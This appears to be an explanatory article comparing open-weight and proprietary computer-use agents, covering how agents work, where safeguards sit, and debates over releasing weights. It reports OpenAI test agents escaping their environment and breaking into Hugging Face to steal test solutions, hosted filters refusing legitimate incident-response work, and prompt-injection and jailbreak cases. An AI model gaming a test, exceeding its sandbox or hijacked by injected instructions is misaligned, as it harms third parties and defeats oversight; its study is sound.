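# Open-weight and proprietary computer-use agents: safety, security and oversight

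## How computer-use agents work and what an open release contains

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer through the same windows and buttons a person would use. A person states a goal in plain words, such as copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet, and the agent looks at the screen, moves the pointer, clicks and types. Some agents also run commands and code. OpenAI launched an early commercial agent, Operator, in January 2025, and its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a research preview for a limited group of users. Computer use has since become a main selling point. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) lists it among the hallmark features of the model, which OpenAI released that September.

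Every agent runs on a model, which consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-6 Astra private, and Anthropic does the same with its Claude models, so customers can use these models only through the companies' services or those of licensed partners. Such models are called proprietary, or closed. Other developers, including teams at Alibaba and the University of Hong Kong, publish weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight. People disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of models that can send mail and move money. Much of the disagreement depends on which protections are included in the download and which remain on a company's servers.

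### The loop

A computer-use model takes in text and images and writes text. A program around it, called the harness, does everything else, including operating the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's developer guide describes the cycle for customers who run their own harness. The harness sends the model the task, and the model replies with a request, for example to click at a point 405 pixels across the screen and 157 down, and then to type a word. The harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out as mouse and keyboard input, and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to write its next request. The cycle ends when the model sends an answer instead of an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. A reply marked "completed" means only that the model has finished writing its request. The harness has not yet carried it out and can still block it.

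Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, put the cycle in symbols. A run is an instruction *I* followed by pairs of states and actions, and at step *i* the model gives each possible next action a probability,

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ),

which depends on the instruction and on everything the model has seen and done so far. A state here is a screenshot. In practice their model keeps three screenshots and a short written line for each earlier step. It can choose among twelve actions: four sorts of click, moving, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing a key, pressing a combination of keys, waiting, and ending the run with a verdict of success or failure. The list has no action for asking the user a question.

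### Four interfaces, and why agents now write code

Screenshots are only one way into a computer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGCUA*, a report from Alibaba, distinguish four interfaces, each of which lets an agent both observe and act:

- **The screen.** The agent sees a picture and clicks or types at a coordinate. This works with any application, since every application has pixels.
- **The accessibility tree.** This is a structured list of a window's elements, with their roles, names and values. The agent can operate a button by name, without moving the user's pointer.
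- **The command line.** The agent runs text commands and reads what they print, which suits work on files and data.
- **Programming interfaces (APIs).** The agent calls an outside service, such as web search, and reads the response.

The agents that researchers published in 2025 worked mostly by clicking. In 2026 OpenAI began to recommend that GPT-6 Astra write short programs that do the clicking, and kept the older format of separate mouse and keyboard actions as an alternative. The reason is that a model that returns a list of clicks has to choose all of them before it sees the result of the first. A program can include a condition (if a dialog box is open, close it), a loop (do this for every row) and a check (confirm that the status now reads "Saved"), and run them all without another call to the model. Zhou and colleagues describe a 64-line program with which GPT-6 Astra updated the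 status of 29 sales leads and checked that the customers' other details had not changed. When they gave models the same access to the screen and command line but let them write programs instead of fixed lists, the number of steps per task fell by 14.8% and scores rose.

Code makes an agent harder to supervise because a user can roughly predict what one click will do but has to read a 64-line program to know what they are approving. In its integration guide, OpenAI tells developers to put permission checks inside the functions that a script calls, because a single script can perform many actions. Zhou and colleagues have the model state the purpose of each program in a sentence or two before it runs, and their harness can show this to the user. That helps, but the model can describe its own code incorrectly.

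### Four kinds of release

"Open" covers packages that differ a great deal, and a downloader's rights differ with them.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a closed service. Customers may send it requests, and OpenAI publishes sample code for the harness. According to Zhou and colleagues, the company withholds the weights, the full prompts, the harness for real devices, the software for controlling those devices and the records of runs. OpenAI does not license the model to customers. Its usage policies apply instead, and it can act against customers who break them.

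**An open harness that calls a closed model.** OpenGCUA has released its harness code and prompts, step-by-step records of test runs by eight models (including GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), and early versions of a harness for real computers and a kit for controlling several devices. It has not yet released a trained model but plans to do so in the next release. Anthropic has offered a similar but smaller reference implementation with an agent loop, example tools and a container to run them in. A user can rewrite every rule in such a harness, but the screenshots still go to OpenAI or Anthropic whenever it calls one of their models. The company's terms also still bind the user, because a licence on harness code covers only that code.

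**Downloadable weights.** Tongyi-MAI Lab's *MAI-UI* presents a family of agent models from the Alibaba team that later wrote OpenGCUA. The models range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters (weights), but the lab lists only the 2-billion and 8-billion sizes as open. SourcePulse's *MAI-UI by Tongyi-MAI*, an entry in a software catalogue, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which generally permits commercial use and use in closed products.

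**Weights with training data and tools.** OpenCUA, from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong with the Chinese company Moonshot AI and others, is the most complete of these releases. It includes models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the tool used to record people at work, the code that processes the recordings, an offline test, and AgentNet, a set of 22,625 tasks that people carried out on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu.

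The recording tool captured screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees while annotators worked on their own computers. Software then merged thousands of small events into compact actions. It paired each click with the screen as it looked before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on the right button would give away the answer. A language model wrote out the reasoning behind each step and marked the annotators' mistakes. With this data, a researcher can look up what the agent learned from, change the examples and train again, which the weights alone do not allow.

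Even OpenCUA's release is incomplete, so outsiders can study the models closely but cannot repeat their training exactly. Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models on 41,428 recordings. The public set holds a little over half of that, because Moonshot AI, which annotated the Ubuntu tasks, agreed to release only 5,000 of them. The written reasoning came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model. The training code was still on the project's to-do list in early 2026, according to the copy of its description in Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCUA*.

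OpenCUA's licence terms are inconsistent. The project's description allows research, educational and commercial use under the MIT licence, which is short and permissive. The download page for the largest model, Wang, Wang and colleagues' *OpenCUA* model card (2025), names the same licence but then says that the models are for research and educational purposes only. A company would do well to ask the lab which statement holds, and to check the terms of Qwen2.5-VL, the Alibaba models on which the three OpenCUA models are based. The project's description and the model card both forbid illegal and harmful use, but this does not technically prevent anyone from running the models for those purposes.

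### Three ways for an agent to do harm

OpenAI grouped the risks of Operator by whether the problem came from the user, the website or the model. Anthropic uses much the same division, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

*Misuse* is harm that the user intends. For example, an employee tells the agent to send customers forged invoices in the firm's name, and the agent causes harm by doing the task well.

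*Hijacking*, or indirect prompt injection, happens when an attacker places instructions in something the agent reads. For example, an employee asks the agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address.

*Unsafe action* can occur without anyone intending harm. Suppose the employee asks the agent to tidy a shared mailbox, and it removes the labels from hundreds of messages that the accounts team had sorted. OpenAI saw this mistake twice when it ran an early version of Operator, without its protections, on 100 everyday requests. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, and the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

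### Where the safeguards sit

Anthropic describes an agent as four layers: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. To compare kinds of release, it is more useful to count the tools as part of the harness and treat the provider's servers as a separate layer, because a download does not include those servers.

Some safeguards are in the weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, distrust instructions that appear on screen and ask before risky steps. On OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activity and asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. Training and prompting together cut the success rate of hijacking attempts across 31 scenarios from 62% to 23%. These figures are nearly two years old and come from OpenAI, but they show that the trained behaviors usually work and sometimes fail.

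A provider therefore adds protections on its own servers. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes classifiers, small filtering models that scan each screenshot for signs of injection and steer the model to check whether an instruction came from the user. Customers can ask Anthropic to switch this off. Operator had a similar monitor, which caught 99% of 77 attempted injections and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. A developer who has published weights can release a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

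The harness holds the approvals, the lists of permitted sites and the limits on steps. The machine determines which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. Anthropic increasingly emphasises the machine and, according to InfoQ, argues that safety should rest on fixed limits there, not solely on permission prompts or trained behaviour. Its engineers explain that better training has made failures less likely, but each new permission increases the damage that one failure could do. A closed model can still run on a machine that is not isolated. Anthropic's coding tool, for example, can operate the user's actual desktop, where the user approves each application and can press Escape to stop.

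| Layer | Typical safeguards | After the weights are downloaded | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trained refusals, caution about on-screen instructions | Remain in the original file | Anyone who retrains the model |
| Provider's system | Injection filters, usage monitoring, account bans | Gone, unless whoever hosts the model builds new ones | The provider or host |
| Harness | Approvals, permitted sites, step limits | Present only if the chosen harness has them | Whoever runs the harness |
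| Machine | Isolation, network rules, file permissions | Remain wherever someone has set them up | The machine's administrator |

Developers routinely retrain open-weight models. OpenCUA is itself a version of Qwen2.5-VL, retrained as an agent with a change to how it encodes position. In October 2025, an outside developer published a compressed copy of the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA model, which XLANG Lab lists among the project's updates.

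With a local model, one person may hold all the powers in the table's last column. The consequences depend on the type of harm. A person intent on misuse can remove every safeguard meant to stop them. An office worried about hijacking or mistakes has every reason to keep the safeguards, but it needs the skill and time to build the ones a provider would have supplied.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay a supplier's £1,840 invoice, which has arrived as a PDF. The office uses GPT-6 Astra with a harness that follows OpenAI's rules on consent.

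The request reaches OpenAI under the office's account. The safeguards at this stage are trained refusals and usage monitoring, and a legitimate payment should trigger neither. The agent then opens the PDF, and the harness sends OpenAI a screenshot of it. If the invoice contains an instruction for software to pay a different account, the model may ignore it because of its training, and OpenAI's safety checks may flag the screen. If they do, the harness should stop and ask the manager. A forged invoice that only shows the wrong account number is harder to catch because it contains no instruction for a filter to detect, so the harness or the manager has to compare the number with the supplier's record.

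Next the agent opens the bank's site, which the harness must have on its list and the machine's network rules must allow. The manager's original request can serve as permission to log in. It can also cover typing in the payment details, provided that it approved that specific use of the data; OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it. Pressing "Pay" is different. The rules require the harness to ask immediately beforehand, every time, whatever the original request said, and so the manager sees the payee and the amount and approves them. Afterwards the harness checks the bank's record of the payment and does not rely on the agent's report. (Operator, in 2025, was more cautious: OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions altogether.)

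Now suppose the office runs OpenCUA-72B on its own hardware. The request and the picture of the invoice never leave the building. This improves privacy, but it also means that no provider watches the account or scans the PDF. At both of these steps, the only safeguard included in the download is whatever caution the model learned in training, though the office can install its own filter. At the bank's site, the list of permitted sites and the network rules work as before, if someone has set them up.

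The payment step needs the most work in the local run. The model has no action for asking permission, and its request to pay will look like any other click, such as an instruction to press the mouse at coordinates (1443, 343). A harness that passes every click straight through will pass this one through without asking the manager. To ask in time, the harness has to identify what is under that point, perhaps from the accessibility tree, or stop the agent whenever the bank's payment page is open. The office could also give the agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them, if its bank offers one. The bank would then enforce the limit for any model the office used.

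## The case for releasing the weights

An office that runs an agent on its own hardware has to build and maintain its own safeguards. People who favour open release think the benefits are worth the work. Some want to study the agents, and others want to keep the contents of private screens off another company's servers. Security teams want a model that will not refuse them in an emergency. Many also worry that a few firms will control the software everyone else works through.

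### Studying and repairing agents

Wang and colleagues built OpenCUA because they expect agents to make consequential decisions on people's behalf, while the developers of the most capable ones keep their training data and methods secret. They argue that researchers need open agents to study "their capabilities, limitations, and risks". In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers of the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, Andrew Ng (2026) argues more broadly that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". The argument assumes that outsiders can find faults that the developer misses or does not disclose, and that using the finished product is not enough to find them.

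OpenCUA offers some support for the second premise. When the team trained a model simply to match each recorded screen with the action a person took next, the model completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of work on a real desktop. Adding written reasoning to the recordings was an important source of later gains. Someone who can only send requests to a commercial agent cannot run an experiment like that.

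Zhou and colleagues similarly complain that outsiders cannot reproduce GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, compare its design with alternatives or work out what drives its costs. Yet their own first release shows that they could learn a lot without the weights. They ran GPT-6 Astra and seven other models in their open harness on OSWorld 2.0, a newer and harder test that gives credit for partial progress. Compared with clicking and typing alone, the harness raised the average score by 19.6 points and cut the number of steps by 53%. They also gave GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max the same four tasks on a real Mac. Qwen3.8-Max completed fewer tasks and produced 19.4 times as much reasoning text.

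The weights matter more for fixing faults. A hospital that finds its open-weight agent obeying instructions hidden in web pages can retrain it or pay someone to, while a customer of a closed service can report the fault and wait for the provider to fix it. So far, though, both projects have mostly reported how well agents complete tasks, so they are better evidence that openness helps people build capable agents than that it makes agents safer.

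### Keeping the screen at home

The screenshots an agent sends to a closed model's provider show whatever is on the screen, such as a patient's record or a private message that pops up during a task.

H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026), a family of computer-use models with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters, offers an alternative. The agent runs on an ordinary Windows or Mac computer, and the model runs either on that machine or on a DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer for AI work, on the same local network. H Company promises that this keeps the work private, "with nothing leaving the user's network". Two compressed versions of the largest model score only about two points below the full version on OSWorld. On the Spark, compression and a better harness together cut the average step from 6.8 seconds to 3.3.

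Microsoft makes the same argument to regulated industries. Yash Lara of Microsoft Research, discussing the small web agent Fara-7B, told VentureBeat that processing screenshots on the user's device creates "pixel sovereignty" and helps organisations comply with HIPAA and GLBA, the American laws on health and financial data. In July 2026 Microsoft published the weights of Fara-7B's successors, the Fara1.5 models, under the MIT licence.

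Local processing keeps screenshots from the model's provider, but data can still leave the machine during a task. If the agent fills in a web form, the website receives the data, and a hijacked agent can send a file to a stranger. Privacy also does not strictly require public weights, because a developer could license a closed model to a hospital and let the hospital run it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their leading models in that way, so an office that wants a capable agent on its own machines will probably choose an open-weight one.

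### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 supports the defence argument. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, many of them open.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test in an isolated environment but switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. On 8 July the agents exploited a flaw in third-party software and reached the internet. They found login credentials exposed online, used them together with weaknesses in Hugging Face's data-processing system, and took control of parts of Hugging Face's production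 infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company concluded in its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, which they had guessed Hugging Face might host. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions spread over four and a half days. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared connected to the test.

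Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring, without knowing whose agents were responsible. To work out what the agents had done, its staff had to go through more than 17,000 log entries, and they wanted language models to do most of the reading. They tried commercial models first, but the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says such filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company did not name the models at first. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work".

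The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They also deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says the log analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials mentioned in it left the company's systems.

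Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

"Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He argues that attackers ignore guardrails, while defenders have to handle the same dangerous material and so run into filters meant for attackers. Defenders therefore need equally capable models that nobody can block, and he thinks open release is the fastest way to get these to everyone, "not just the biggest companies".

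### How far the episode supports open release

Ng contrasts the closed model that carried out the attack, and the other closed models that failed to help, with the open model that did help. The point about the attack is the weakest. OpenAI's models were closed, but they were running inside OpenAI's laboratory without the protections that apply to customers, and OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have flagged what they did. The attack shows that a developer can lose control of a model it has kept to itself, and publishing the weights would not have prevented that.

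The refusals are better evidence, although they were reported by Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. They also fit Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published about two weeks before the disclosure, which says the company deliberately sets its filters to block some security requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5 it had made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch, so defenders were bound to have some requests blocked.

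Open weights are not necessarily the remedy. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, responded to the incident by saying that American companies should not limit their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble, which is an argument for looser filters on closed models. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

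This incident also did not involve computer use, since GLM-5.2 read text logs rather than operating a graphical interface. A hosted agent might similarly refuse if an analyst asked it to open a suspicious attachment on an isolated machine and click through whatever appeared. But an open model's success with logs is little evidence of how well an open agent would handle that job. Hugging Face also had the hardware to run a large model at short notice. A reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether a small organisation could do anything useful with a much smaller model, which is a fair question given Delangue's reference to "everyone".

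### Trusted access for defenders

Developers of closed models respond by checking who is asking. Five months before the break-in, OpenAI started a scheme that places fewer restrictions on users it has verified. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI admits that its restrictions had got in the way of good-faith work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in some code might come from its owner or from a thief. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI argues that defenders should have broad access to advanced abilities, but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

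Anthropic also had a verification programme, but in July it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Fable. Some categories, including mass data theft and writing ransomware, stayed blocked even for verified users. Verification might have got Hugging Face further with Opus, but logs of a data theft could still have set off the filter.

After the attack, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and offered to help its staff use OpenAI's models to strengthen their defences. According to the journalist Alexander Martin, this meant access to frontier models without the restrictive safety filters. Delangue wanted more, and called for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for the release of the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). OpenAI published a long technical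 report in August. It also allowed a form of outside inspection, but by its own invitation, when it brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

Both companies have since widened their schemes. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, giving priority to organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. By then OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October, has a tier called Defense Access that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. Individuals as well as organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

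A team in Hugging Face's position could now get approval for much of the work that the filters blocked in July. The team would need to apply before a break-in, because two days is a long time to wait during one. Using an open-weight model also takes preparation, and Hugging Face advises defenders to have a local model "vetted and ready before an incident".

The more lasting difference is in the conditions of access. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, warns that approved users may still face some refusals, and reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. A model on the defender's own machines has none of these conditions. The July episode is therefore a good reason to keep a capable local model in reserve, but it is a weaker reason to think that defenders cannot rely on hosted models at all.

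### Who controls everyday software

A provider can also lose the ability to serve its customers. On 12 June 2026, a month before the break-in, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 in late June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

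Supporters of open weights see a general danger in relying on agents that someone else runs. If agents become the usual way to book travel, file accounts and answer mail, whoever runs them decides which tasks they will do and for whom, and can change those decisions overnight. If only a few companies run the good ones, those companies, and the governments with power over them, gain some control over a lot of ordinary work. Open weights limit that control because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

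Ng also believes that much talk of AI safety is an attempt to win regulation that favours companies with closed models, and that these companies are lobbying harder because open models have almost caught up. His letter gives little evidence for this. Both sides have commercial interests, and Ng himself cites the investor Bill Gurley's point that open-sourcing is a well-established business strategy.

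The June shutdown shows that customers can lose access to a closed model for reasons that have nothing to do with them. But not everyone it hurt concluded that they needed open weights. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a protest letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to reverse the restrictions on the two closed Anthropic models.

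Open weights do not remove every dependence, either. A government can forbid companies to use a model even if it cannot delete the copies, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. The supply is also narrower than the number of releases suggests, since Holo3.1 and OpenCUA both build on Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, existing copies would still work, but the teams that build on them would need another source for newer models.

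## The case for keeping the weights closed

Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model. Some people see this as the main reason to withhold the weights of a dangerous model, and they made that argument years before agents could use a computer well. Supporters of open weights say it protects users.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a developer can let customers use a model without giving them a copy, by keeping the weights on its own servers and providing access through an interface. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that print DNA to order and have to screen the orders in case a customer wants to build a weapon. The developer can decide who uses the model and for what, watch for violations, block offenders and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. It also has to stop customers from copying or altering the model, because anyone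 who can retrain it can remove its restrictions.

Publishing only part of a system does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive replies. The researchers published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of it.

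Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) used similar reasoning in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* to conclude that developers should not openly release some future highly capable models, "at least not initially". They accepted that open release had so far brought large net benefits for most software and AI. With ordinary software, openness helps defenders more than attackers. They expected this balance to shift as models improved, because faults in a model take a long time to study, fixes are seldom simple, and developers cannot make downstream users install them. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks.

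In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, accepted parts of this argument. It warned that making a model's weights public could plausibly increase the risks to public safety, because malicious users can remove safety features and build on what remains.

The best-known advocate in 2026 is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed an open letter against federal limits on open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. In a statement published by Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he rejected the letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.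 In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to organise. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. An article in Tech Policy Press goes further and argues for outlawing open-weight models that fail safety assessments.

Anthropic makes its money from closed models, so Amodei's position also suits its business. The case for keeping weights closed is based on what a developer can no longer do after publishing them.

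### What a developer gives up

The June shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model in under five hours. The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to a company statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. That evening, Willison ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. It received a reply at 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could only have asked people to stop using them.

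A developer may need to recall a model that looked safe at release. Shevlane pointed out that a technology's effects are hard to forecast and depend partly on what other tools appear later. For example, Zhou and colleagues raised models' scores on computer-use tasks by changing only the harness, so a model that passes its tests today could become considerably more capable when someone writes a better harness next year. The developer can then retest a closed model and add restrictions, but can't restrict copies of an open one that are already in use.

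The filters on a provider's servers do not come with downloaded weights either. To measure the hacking ability of closed models, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with these filters switched off to reduce refusals, but left the trained safeguards in place (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). This suggests that the filters had been blocking work that the models themselves would have done. CAISI also warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can remove its trained refusals.

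Developers of closed models can also impose a fix on every user. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter in about two weeks, and it was in place for all users when the model returned on 1 July. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. With an open-weight model, honest users might install a corrected version, but anyone exploiting the flaw would keep the old one.

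Finally, developers that release a model's weights can't see what people do with the copies they run themselves. For Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that are each harmless on their own. Running an agent locally lets a hospital keep its screenshots from the provider, but it also means that no provider can notice a fraudster's activity or close the account. Hosted monitoring is imperfect too, since a banned customer can sometimes return under another name or buy access from an illicit reseller.

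### Reach through the screen

Agents that work through the graphical interface are also harder for online services to block than programs that use a programming interface. A ticket seller that does not want software to buy its tickets can decline to offer a programming interface, or it can issue keys to approved programs and cancel the key of any that misbehaves. A computer-use agent needs neither the interface nor a key. It opens the seller's ordinary website, logs in with a customer's account, reads the page and clicks "Buy". The seller cannot shut agents out of the website without shutting out customers as well. The same holds for a bank, a social network or a government benefits office, so an agent can reach any service that its user can.

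If the agent runs on a closed model, the model's provider can also stop it. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse banking transactions, which covered every bank, including banks unaware of Operator. A ticket seller that notices abuse can complain to the provider, which can ban the account responsible or block all its customers' agents from the site. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, the seller can only pursue the user, and may not be able to identify them.

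Services have other defences, such as demanding proof of identity, limiting purchases per account, confirming payments by phone and looking for suspicious behaviour. The problem is also not entirely new, because programs that click through websites have existed for many years. Those programs tend to break when a page changes, whereas an agent can read the new page and carry on, which makes automated abuse easier to maintain. But a provider's control over closed agents only helps if the provider polices how customers use them.

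In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, who attributes much of the danger to the harness because it gives a model access to files and lets it run code. Anyone can already download a good harness, though, so the weights are the main part that a developer can still withhold.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

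Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models shows what a developer can do while it controls the weights. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model with strong computer-use skills, but the company worried most about its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage internal systems.

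On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. To give defenders a head start, it instead offered access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allow only cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". But Anthropic's safety policy did not require it, so the public was relying on the company's judgement.

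By June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were good enough for a wider release. It offered the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5 and, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers as Mythos 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months.

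Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The safeguard therefore does not depend entirely on Opus refusing. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone could have run Fable 5 without the classifiers.

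Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short early test. The Amazon researchers' technique was much narrower, and Anthropic maintains that it unlocked only routine defensive work. The company does not expect to stop every jailbreak. It wants to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely. It can catch them only while the traffic passes through its servers.

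### The cost to honest users

These controls also stop legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when filters blocked its investigation of the July break-in. Anthropic admits that Fable 5's safeguards are stricter than it would like. At launch they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but biologists and chemists had most requests in their fields passed to the weaker model. The filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon report also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

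Anthropic's approach is to vary the controls by user. For example, it planned to give selected life scientists a version of the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still on. This is sensible for people who can get approved. Foerster told Hall that some providers offer special access for defensive security research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Some of them will understandably turn to open models.

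Selective access also gives the company that grants it a lot of power. Shevlane replied that publishing a model lets each person use it as they like but gives them no say in how others use it. To share that power, governments or independent bodies would have to set the terms of access. Shevlane also doubted that the weak gain most from free technology, giving the example of handcuffs, which benefit the police more than anyone else when they become widely available. These are fair points, but government involvement does not guarantee good decisions. According to Anthropic's statement, the June order gave no specific details of the national security concern behind it.

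### When an equal model is free

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers will stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities once capable models are freely available. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. The Amazon episode gives him some support. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the researchers' report, so withdrawing Fable 5 did not make that ability unavailable.

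No open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview when Anthropic restricted it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap held, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

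Keeping the weights closed therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers think companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open ones. Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws by the time Anthropic announced it, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until the software's owner fixes it and users install the fix. Patches do less to stop an agent that commits fraud through an ordinary website, where stronger identity checks and better fraud detection would be more useful. Closed models that lead in hacking may not lead in everyday desktop work, and withholding another model achieves little where open agents are already as good.

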